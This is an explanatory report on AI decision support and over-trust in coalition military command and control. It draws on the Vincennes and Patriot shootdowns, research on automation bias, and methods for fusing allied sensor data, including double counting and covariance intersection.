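# AI-supported command and control in coalition military operations: situational awareness and the risk of over-trust

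## Command and control, situational awareness and trust: the basic ideas

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and equipment by which a military commander directs forces. Much of it is office work, in which headquarters staff gather reports, work out what they mean, choose what to do, send orders and check the result. Over the past decade the United States and its allies have brought artificial intelligence into that work, chiefly through AI decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions but leave the decision to a person. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for US forces and, in a separate version, for NATO.

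Modern sensors produce far more data than a staff can read, and the side that makes sense of it sooner can act first. Software can help, but officers may come to depend on it more than its reliability justifies. In a coalition, which here includes standing alliances such as NATO, the forces of several states act together while each state keeps final authority over its own. The problem is awkward for coalitions because their officers often work from information that another country's sensors and software produced, and they may have no way of checking it.

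Soldiers tend not to distinguish "command" from "control", and neither does NATO's definition. In *AI in Military C2-Systems*, an introduction from NATO's centre of expertise on command and control, van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this definition as circular. They quote an alternative from the researchers McCann and Pigeau, in which command is the "creative expression of human will" that a mission needs, and control is the set of structures and processes that command devises to manage risk. This distinction is useful for thinking about AI because software can plainly take over a good deal of control in this sense, while it is much less clear what it would mean for software to take over command.

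Command and control has also widened in scope, because a multi-domain operation coordinates action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Armies, navies and air forces have long planned "joint" operations, but JAPCC, NATO's air power centre, describes that approach as focused on the separate services. It dates the alliance's formal move beyond the joint approach to 19 May 2023, when all member states approved a multi-domain concept. NATO Allied Command Transformation's definition also includes synchronising with non-military activities. A raid on one air-defence site might depend on a satellite pass, a cyber operation, two air forces and a civilian airspace agency, and someone has to combine their reports.

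### One radar contact, from sensor to order

Suppose that at two in the morning one coalition member's radar detects a small object flying low and slowly towards a tense border from the far side. The object transmits no identification. A second member's frigate is tracking a contact in roughly the same place, and a third member has intercepted a radio call that may be related.

This is collection, and it already requires a judgement about whether these three reports describe one object or several. Data fusion combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is where. Computers have fused radar tracks for decades. AI extends fusion to messier material such as video, satellite images and text, and van Rijn and colleagues present this filtering and correlating as the main remedy for data overload.

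The intelligence staff then has to interpret the result. A drone, a smuggler's light aircraft and a private pilot with a dead transponder could all produce this track. AI can compare it with past traffic, flag it as unusual and attach a probable label, but the software may lack context. For example, the host nation's liaison officer might know that spotter planes from the local fishing fleet fly this coast every autumn, a pattern missing from the training data.

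The label then goes onto the common operating picture, the shared display of friendly, enemy and civilian positions and activity from which a headquarters works. Militaries have not settled whether every headquarters must see the same picture. The Pentagon's official definition, according to Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003), was "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command". Sõnaveeb's entry for *COP*, in an Estonian database of military terms, lists that wording beside another that allows a picture "tailored to the user's requirements" if the underlying data are common. Coalitions can hardly avoid some tailoring, because states do not share everything with every ally. Two officers may therefore think they are discussing the same map when they are looking at different ones. AI is used at this stage to select what to highlight, and a 70 per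 cent guess can appear as the same red symbol as a certainty unless the designers show the difference.

Planners next draft courses of action, which are candidate plans for achieving the task. The options might be to send two fighters to look, alert a missile battery, telephone the neighbour's air-traffic controllers, or wait. Language models can suggest courses of action, and other software can rank them. The commander then decides. Van Rijn and colleagues say there are no plans to delegate this decision to systems such as Maven, though by this point software may have shaped every item in front of her.

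Her decision becomes an order. Software can work out which aircraft has the fuel to get there and draft the message, but the nearest fighters belong to a fourth country, whose government may have to agree. The last step is assessment. The pilots report what they found, the staff corrects the map, and AI may help compare new images with old ones. The results guide the next round of collection.

The US Air Force colonel John Boyd summarised all this as observe, orient, decide and act, usually known as the OODA loop. He argued that whoever completes the loop faster can act before the opponent has understood the last move. NATO's C2 cycle divides the same work more finely, which makes it easier to see where AI fits. AI that describes or predicts mostly supports sensing and processing data, while AI that predicts or prescribes (recommends what to do) supports sensemaking and decision. An early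 error carries through the rest of the cycle, so a wrong label can become an assumption in someone's plan within minutes.

### A correct map and a wrong commander

Situational awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. These three parts come from the engineering psychologist Mica Endsley, who arranged them as levels, each depending on the one below, in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (1994). At the first level, a tactical commander knows the location, type, number and movement of forces in the area. At the second, she understands what three enemy aircraft flying close together in a particular place indicate about the enemy's objectives. At the third, she can predict how they are likely to attack, which gives her time to choose a response. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (2026), a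 review of newer work, still calls this the dominant framework in fields from aviation to healthcare.

Writers define "situational awareness" differently, which matters when a vendor claims that its software improves it. Van Rijn and colleagues use the term only for the "what" and "where", and call the rest situational understanding. Software that improves awareness in their sense may not improve Endsley's second and third levels at all.

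Even if the map correctly shows the radar contact as one object with the right position, speed and heading, the commander can still misjudge what it is or what it will do next. She may take it for a reconnaissance drone because the last three contacts on that track were drones, when it is a private plane whose pilot is lost. Or she may correctly identify it as a drone but expect it to turn back at the border as the earlier ones did, when it is in fact guiding artillery.

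Endsley's account of memory explains why experienced people make such mistakes. They match what they perceive to patterns they already know and fill the gaps with default expectations until something contradicts them. This usually works well and very quickly. *An Introduction to the Concept of Situational Awareness* (Pew, 1994) describes a case where it failed. A Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit, interrupted during their checklist, took off without setting the flaps and crashed. They had just received a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and when the aircraft responded badly they treated the symptoms as windshear.

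How people read a situation matters because it often settles the decision. Endsley cites studies of fire commanders who rarely compared alternatives; once they had classified the fire, they knew how to respond. If headquarters staff work the same way, software that supplies the classification does more than inform the decision, even when a human formally makes it.

Endsley also applied the idea to teams, with a demanding standard. If two people need the same fact, both must know it. In the example, the host nation's liaison officer may know about the fishing planes while the fighter pilots do not. Giving everyone the same screen would fix that only if the screen showed the fact.

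### Relying on software too much, or too little

Lee and See's multidisciplinary review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

Over-trust is relying on a system more than its reliability in the situation justifies. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is right. Lee and See do not use that term, but they describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. In a headquarters, staff might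 ignore a correct warning about the drone because the software raised a false alarm last week. Van Rijn and colleagues expect something similar when AI produces an unconventional insight that a commander cannot verify.

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine did not flag. Psychologists call the first an error of commission, as when a watch officer accepts the label "hostile" although the frigate's report contradicts it. Missing a second aircraft because no alert sounded is an error of omission.

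In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that prompted them about events. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong directions for six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those directions.

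The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94, yet they still followed it against instruments they knew to be accurate. This suggests that a warning label may not be enough. But the students with the aid also did better overall, with about 89 per cent of responses correct, against 84 per cent for those without it. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and researchers have since tested military versions of the question. Still, the pattern explains why the problem is hard, since an aid can improve average performance while making people worse when it fails.

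Trust is calibrated when people's reliance on a system rises and falls with its reliability. Sometimes this means not intervening. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy pilots leave the control stick alone while a catapult launches their F/A-18, because the flight computer handles the launch better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. In the headquarters, staff with calibrated trust would accept the software's position for the contact on a clear night but doubt its label, and would doubt both once someone starts jamming the radar.

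### Approving and judging

A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, whereas a human on the loop can only supervise and intervene while the system acts by itself. Weapons policy makes the same distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons classifies them by the operator's role, and that a person on the loop can monitor and halt an engagement. In the version of the primer that USNI News carried in 2023, a weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that a person has selected.

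People are poorly suited to being on the loop because their attention fades during passive monitoring. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 as an example. The pilots failed to check the engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned, and by the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover.

Decision-support software keeps a person in the loop by definition, but that person can approve an action with one click, without judging it. To judge it, a commander has to know what the label "hostile" is based on, have something to compare it with, and have the time and standing to say no. In Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy device of the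 1980s. It halted so often with unexplained errors that its operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. Before investigators found the flaws in the software, six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal, in treatments that a human had confirmed.

Writers disagree about how far such cases should slow the military's adoption of AI. Those who want faster adoption start from the enemy, as Boyd did. Van Rijn and colleagues hold that a satisfactory decision in time generally beats a flawless one that comes late. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, written for the British think tank RUSI, argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer an adequate answer, and that people still do too many military tasks that technology does better and faster. On this view, a headquarters that is slow to use AI may lose to one that is not, and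 its own soldiers and civilians will suffer for the delay. Dickerson fears the empty signature more, because it produces "confidence without control", which he considers worse than no oversight. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, share some of that fear and warn that the volume of data may overwhelm human oversight, yet they recommend that Denmark use more AI in its headquarters. Much of the disagreement is about whether a headquarters should use the minutes that software saves to give the person who has to judge more time or to increase the tempo of operations.

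## 1988 to 2003: Air-defence computers and the first fatal errors of trust

Armed forces first gave computers a large share of command and control in air defence, where a fast jet or a missile leaves a crew only minutes to decide. In the 1980s the US Navy equipped cruisers with Aegis, which links a powerful radar to computers that track many aircraft at once, and the US Army fielded Patriot, a land-based missile system that does much the same. Both applied rules that programmers had written, whereas modern AI learns from data. Crews using each system killed people by mistake, and investigators then compared the system's records with what the crew had believed.

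### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, and its crew also had reasons to fear an air attack. Intelligence had warned of some kind of assault over the American holiday weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the *Stark*, the year before. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

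Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it as unknown and assumed hostile. The sailor in charge of identification checked the airline timetable at his console, but no airliner was due out at that time.

He also had the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and displays the code that its transponder returns. At about 06:50 he saw a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Flight 655 never sent that code. It sent only a type of code that both civilian and military aircraft use, and Aegis recorded this correctly throughout. The sailor's separate IFF display did not follow the aircraft after he selected it, but kept querying its location at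 that moment until he moved the setting by hand. He left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. He was probably reading the reply of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, carried to the ship by unusual atmospheric conditions.

The label spread within a minute. Another operator tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screens, and the crew of *Vincennes* told the task force commander, on another ship, that they would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, provided that they warned it first, but he had no usable live data link to check the identification. One officer on *Vincennes* noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing and called out that it might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two sailors concluded that it was a pilgrimage flight, but the officer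 they remembered telling did not remember hearing it. The crew of *Vincennes* kept broadcasting warnings on the distress frequencies, but the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and air-traffic control, was probably not listening.

Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he would expect from a fighter. In the last minute, a petty officer began calling out, and eventually yelling, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Aegis recorded it climbing, from 11,230 feet at 16 miles to 12,000 feet at 14 miles and 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile. The missile struck at 13,500 feet, seven minutes after the aircraft took off, and killed all 290 people on board.

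The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared in a small readout on individual consoles, including the one directly in front of the officer who advised Rogers on air threats. He passed on the petty officer's reports without checking the readout, and testified that the data had meant nothing to him because he "reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. A Navy medical team described the petty officer's mistake as "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, his mind distorted the readings that did not fit. Several of the crew later recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

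Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, since an aircraft that ignored warnings and flew straight at the ship would still have been presumed hostile. Crowe's view seems too generous, because Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

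According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the inquiry would condemn Aegis, but it blamed the operators. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) likewise treats the case as one of bias against a machine that was right. That is correct for the altitude, but the paper is wrong to say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The F-14 label came from a sailor who believed a reading on a display. Nobody testified to distrusting the altitude readout. The people who mattered were busy and listened to a colleague instead of checking it.

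### The psychology of automation in the 1990s

*Humans and Automation* (1997), by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, defined terms for such failures. Misuse is over-trust in automation, and disuse is neglect of automation that would help, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who remain. The *Vincennes* crew's neglect of the altitude readout was in effect disuse, though false alarms did not cause it.

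Linda Skitka's experiment had tested students, who followed about two-thirds of a computer aid's wrong directions. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots similar opportunities to err in a simulator. The pilots made both kinds of error. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation had not flagged. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, although those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that the simulator had never displayed, much as the *Vincennes* crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Comparable tests on officer cadets, such as the one at West Point in 2025, came much later.

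In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens then proposed a more detailed way to describe automation. They divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, on a ten-level scale. At level one the person does everything. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, at level six it acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, and at level ten it acts alone and ignores the person.

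By this measure, the Aegis system on *Vincennes* automated much of the information acquisition but left people to work out what the aircraft was. Patriot in 2003 did much more of the analysis itself.

### A British Tornado and an American battery

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, roughly level five, the computer picks out threats but an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, roughly level six, the computer fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's history of how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work lower down, in crowded airspace, where its rules were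 "brittle" and handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. For this reason, the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to work through the engagement. In Hawley's account, the apparent success made the Army complacent. The Army reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that applied the research on automation to air defence and argued for caution, but he "got nowhere" with the people responsible.

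The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. A US Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly at the battery.

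The software had classified the track as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The British board thought they should have been much narrower and matched to the missiles Iraq actually had.

Two IFF checks could have corrected the label. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted check, was working, but the Tornado did not answer. The board concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. The ground crew had tested the transponder successfully before the engines started. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The board faulted the battery for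 this, although a transponder without power would presumably have answered neither check.

The crew had about one minute. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. They launched, and both airmen died. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

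American software had therefore classified a British aircraft using criteria that the Royal Air Force had not set. The Americans in the battery could not see that the aircraft's transponder was faulty. Part of the aircraft's normal descent looked like an attack, which the British airmen had no way of knowing. The officers who planned the return routes had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were or what their missiles could reach. This happened even though the headquarters structure had senior British officers and liaison staff at several levels.

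The allies blamed each other at first, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004), and their later explanations of the accident also differed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British board accepted both points but listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army used it. The board also praised American cooperation, but the *Twenty-First Report* of the British parliament's Select Committee on Public Accounts says the inquiry was delayed partly because it was difficult to obtain US technical data in a format that British systems could read.

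### The second shootdown

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April 2003 radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley describes how the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

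An Army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the shot in flight, so it recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The task force found three main shortfalls behind the accidents. Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The various air-defence systems did not share tracks reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks,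 but in Iraq the nine missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition sorties.

Calibrated trust was so difficult partly because Patriot's error rate looked very low per sortie but was high per engagement. The system shot down a coalition aircraft on about one sortie in 20,000, while two of its 11 engagements, nearly one in five, were against friendly aircraft. An operator about to fire needed the second figure, and nothing in training or on the screen would have suggested it. The problem also affected crews from four other nations, which supplied 22 of the roughly 60 Patriot units in the war.

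### Army practice and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues set the two systems side by side to isolate the effect of organisation. By their account, Aegis and Patriot offer closely matching settings:

| What the machine does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the contact; a person identifies it | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies the contact by set rules | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
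| Picks out threats; a person decides to fire | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

The Army and Navy used these settings differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the Army's training favoured rote drills over judgement. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a single track, and a 1991 training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can build automation bias into their doctrine and training, but accept that neither service's approach removes the risk.

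It is unclear whether organisation and training affect the risk more than the machine does. Patriot's history is good evidence that they matter, since the Army first advised against automatic mode and later made it the default. The comparison with the Navy is weaker. The Navy manual dates from three years after *Vincennes*, so it may reflect lessons from the disaster rather than earlier habits. Under the manual, sailors must also assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come, and Patriot's software treated a missing reply in much the same way. The two services also had different jobs, and stopping ballistic missiles requires more automation. Finally, a handful of accidents cannot show which approach was safer without a count of how many tracks each system handled.

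The Tornado case does not separate the causes either. Better training might have saved the aircraft, but so might narrower criteria, a working transponder or access to the wider air picture. The criteria were part of the machine, but someone in the organisation chose to load them.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, argues by contrast that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The F-18 shootdown is the best evidence for this. Commanders had recognised the danger and changed the procedure to add human judgement, but the automatic mode left almost no point at which a person could intervene, and their workaround turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. On *Vincennes*, too, a large screen that showed altitude or an IFF display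 that followed the selected aircraft, both of which Fogarty recommended, might have stopped the sequence of errors.

The evidence suggests that organisation and training affect how often a machine's errors lead to mistaken engagements, but only within limits set by its designers. After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right and taught trainees to question its classifications, but Hawley reports that it did not lengthen training substantially. He had also become less sure that training could be enough. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, but also that people are bad at staying alert for long periods and then intervening within seconds. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, finds that many short-range systems in automatic mode can go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds,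 whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

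## 1999 to 2017: Allies connect their networks but keep separate authority

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 could not see the wider air picture. Headquarters had the same problem to a lesser degree, because each state kept its secrets on its own network. In the 1999 Kosovo air war, the United States planned its stealth aircraft and cruise missile missions in an American-only tasking order, separate from the one it shared with NATO.

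Separate networks became a much greater problem in Afghanistan. ISAF, the NATO-led force, grew from about 5,000 troops around Kabul to well over 100,000 from 48 countries by 2010. RAND's *Lessons Learned from the Afghan Mission Network* (Serena, Porche and colleagues, 2014), a study for the US Army, lists four main networks that ISAF headquarters had been using: the American secret network SIPRNet, an American network for counter-terrorism partners, ISAF's secret network and NATO's.

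### One report, two maps

Releasability concerns whether a state may show a piece of classified information to its allies, and to which ones. In a hypothetical case from 2007, an American drone over Uruzgan province films four men digging beside a road at night. A Dutch patrol plans to use the road at dawn. An American analyst writes two paragraphs on SIPRNet. The first describes the video, and the second reports that an intercepted phone call connects one of the men to a known bomb-maker.

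The analyst has to mark each paragraph with the countries that may read it. She marks the first as releasable to ISAF members and the second as not releasable to any foreigners, because it would reveal whose phone calls the Americans can intercept. If she is unsure, she may well put the stricter marking on everything, since sharing too much is more likely to get her into trouble than sharing too little.

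A disclosure officer, who has authority to release information to foreigners, then reviews the report. He deletes the second paragraph and may round the coordinates to hide how sharp the camera is. If the intercept had come from another country, he would need that country's consent to release it. People did this work by hand. Machine-assisted disclosure became a serious prospect for the alliance only in 2025 and 2026, with NATO's common AI system.

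The cleared report is still on the wrong network. Someone can retype it at an ISAF terminal or send it through a guard, a gateway that inspects each message and passes only what fits its rules. RAND found that guards worked for data with a fixed structure, such as one field for the time and another for the coordinates. They could not properly filter the PDF and Word files that staffs used to share information with its context. So the drone pictures and the analyst's explanation stay on the original network, and the Dutch receive one line about suspicious activity at an approximate location.

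By dawn, even though everyone has followed the rules, the American map shows a probable roadside bomb with a name attached. The Dutch map shows a vague marker, or nothing if the review took all night.

### The Afghan Mission Network and its successor

Britain and the United States built partial connections to the ISAF network from about 2006. At a US military conference in Qatar in 2008, participants proposed that American users in Afghanistan work on a network on the same side of the security boundary as their allies' networks, so that reports would not have to cross it. RAND records the advice as "Don't use guards if you want robust sharing with NATO," referring to the systems that filter data passing between networks.

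General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded ISAF, ordered its members to share information on a single network, and the Afghan Mission Network began operating in 2010. This went against habit. In Route Fifty's *Battlefield network connects allied forces in Afghanistan* (2010), an American general said that under the old norm only US commanders commanded US formations, and "the U.S. military fights on SIPRNet".

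The network's core was ISAF's secret network, and each state attached an extension that it ran itself, such as Britain's Overtask. At first it carried chat, email, telephone calls, web pages and video conferences, and later also incident reports and the positions of friendly units. In the Uruzgan example, the analyst could now write her first paragraph directly on the shared network, where the Dutch would see it as soon as the Americans did, while her second paragraph would remain on SIPRNet.

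RAND credits the network with moving the coalition from "need to know" to "need to share" and with improving situational awareness. That judgement rests on interviews, site visits and documents, and nobody seems to have compared decisions made before and after the network was introduced. Sharing more widely also meant relaxing security protections. Still, the users' case is easy to believe. In Federal News Network's *DoD learns important lesson in developing coalition network*, Brigadier Andy Bristow, chief of staff of the British contingent, called it "almost extraordinary that it is extraordinary", since he considered such a network a basic prerequisite for combat.

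NATO wanted the next coalition to start with a working network instead of waiting years for one. It responded with Federated Mission Networking (FMN), a set of agreed standards and procedures from which the members of a mission can assemble a network. FMN was originally called "Future Mission Networking", according to *Blockchain-Enabled Management Framework for Federated Coalition Networks* (2025). NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) describes three layers: NATO's Military Committee is responsible for the overall direction; working groups of NATO, its members and outside partners maintain the specifications; and each mission builds its own network from them.

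The specifications come out in numbered versions called spirals. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that the US Joint Staff drew on the second or third spiral when operations in support of Ukraine began, so FMN had uses beyond exercises. But NATO cannot compel its members to comply. NATO (2025) lists failure to meet the specifications as a shortfall that reduces its ability to command the forces assigned to it, yet its digital strategy (NATO, 2026) only advises and "strongly" encourages nations to align. Common standards can ensure that a Dutch computer can read the American report, but an American disclosure officer still decides whether to send it.

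### How a computer combines reports

Once allies share reports, software has to combine them into one picture. Most classical methods do this mainly through prediction and weighted averaging.

The software first decides whether a new report belongs to an existing track, a step called association. It predicts where each tracked object should be and draws a region around that point, larger if the prediction is uncertain. A report inside the region probably concerns the same object. When two aircraft fly close together, a report may fit both, so the software either picks the nearer one or keeps both possibilities open until more reports arrive. A mistake can merge two aircraft into one or make one aircraft appear twice.

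Next it estimates position. The standard tool, the Kalman filter, takes a weighted average of the prediction and the new measurement, with more weight on the more precise one. If both have a typical error of 100 metres, the estimate falls halfway between them, and the filter calculates its typical error as about 71 metres. That figure is accurate as long as the two errors are independent, because independent errors partly cancel.

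To estimate whether a contact is hostile, the software starts with the odds before the latest report and multiplies them by how many times more likely that report would be if the contact were hostile than if it were not. Suppose the odds based on past traffic are 1 to 4, a 20 per cent probability. A patrol aircraft then reports a radar emission that is four times more likely if the contact is hostile. The odds become 1 to 1, a 50 per cent probability.

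Allies often exchange finished estimates instead of raw sensor data, because raw data take up more network capacity and reveal more about the sensor. The receiving software must therefore also combine one ally's estimates with another's. The assumption that these estimates are independent can then fail without anyone noticing.

### Counting one report twice

Two allies receive the patrol aircraft's report, and each passes it on in its own format as part of a national assessment. The headquarters mistakes the two assessments for separate evidence and multiplies by four twice.

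| Times the headquarters counts the report | Odds that the contact is hostile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Once | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Twice | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three times | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A single ambiguous emission has led to near-certainty, although nobody has lied or miscalculated. If two aircraft had made independent observations, 80 per cent would have been correct. The commander cannot tell from the number on the screen whether the observations were independent, and agreement among three allies would reassure even a careful commander.

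Engineers call this double counting or rumour propagation. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule that avoids it, which is to multiply the two estimates and then divide by the estimate that the shared data alone would support. In the example, each ally holds odds of 1, and their shared data (the past traffic and the one report) also support odds of 1. The combined odds are therefore 1 × 1 ÷ 1, which is still 50 per cent. A headquarters that believes the allies share only the traffic history divides by ¼ instead and gets odds of 4 to 1.

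Position estimates have the same problem. *State Estimation* (2026) shows that combining an estimate with itself halves the stated variance, which is the square of the typical error, even though nobody has learned anything. If two headquarters hold the same track with an error of 100 metres, and they swap and combine their copies five times, both will display an error of about 18 metres while the true error is still 100 metres. Connecting more networks makes such loops more likely, so a coalition that has solved its problem of missing reports can start counting the same report more than once.

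### Two remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to attach a provenance record to every report, listing the sensor it came from and the earlier reports it drew on. Software can then recognise when two assessments share an origin and count the shared part once.

Funk and colleagues warn that such records become cumbersome in large networks, and they are not always enough. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) describes a small network where one member receives the same estimate by several routes. The member can remove the extra copies exactly only if it also has the original from a direct link.

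Secrecy makes this worse in a coalition, because the disclosure officer who removes the source to make a report releasable also removes the information that would expose a duplicate. A serial number that reveals nothing about the source could help, at least while allies pass the report on intact. It helps much less once an analyst has merged the report into a broader judgement that cites no sources.

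Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a method in 1997, covariance intersection, that needs no record of where anything came from. For a position along one line, with P₁ and P₂ as the variances of the two estimates, the two formulas are:

- Ordinary fusion, for independent errors: 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂
- Covariance intersection: 1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

The inverse of the variance measures how much information an estimate contains. Ordinary fusion adds all the information from two estimates. Covariance intersection adds a fraction ω (between 0 and 1) of the information from one and the remaining fraction, 1 − ω, from the other, so combining two copies of the same estimate never yields more information than one copy contains. The same fractions weight the two positions. Software usually chooses ω to minimize the resulting uncertainty. For positions in two or three dimensions, covariance matrices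 replace the variances.

With covariance intersection, the error in the loop between two headquarters stays at 100 metres however often they exchange estimates. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that the method never understates the uncertainty, even when the estimates are correlated in unknown ways, provided that neither estimate understated its own uncertainty. An ally's overconfident tracker therefore still corrupts the result.

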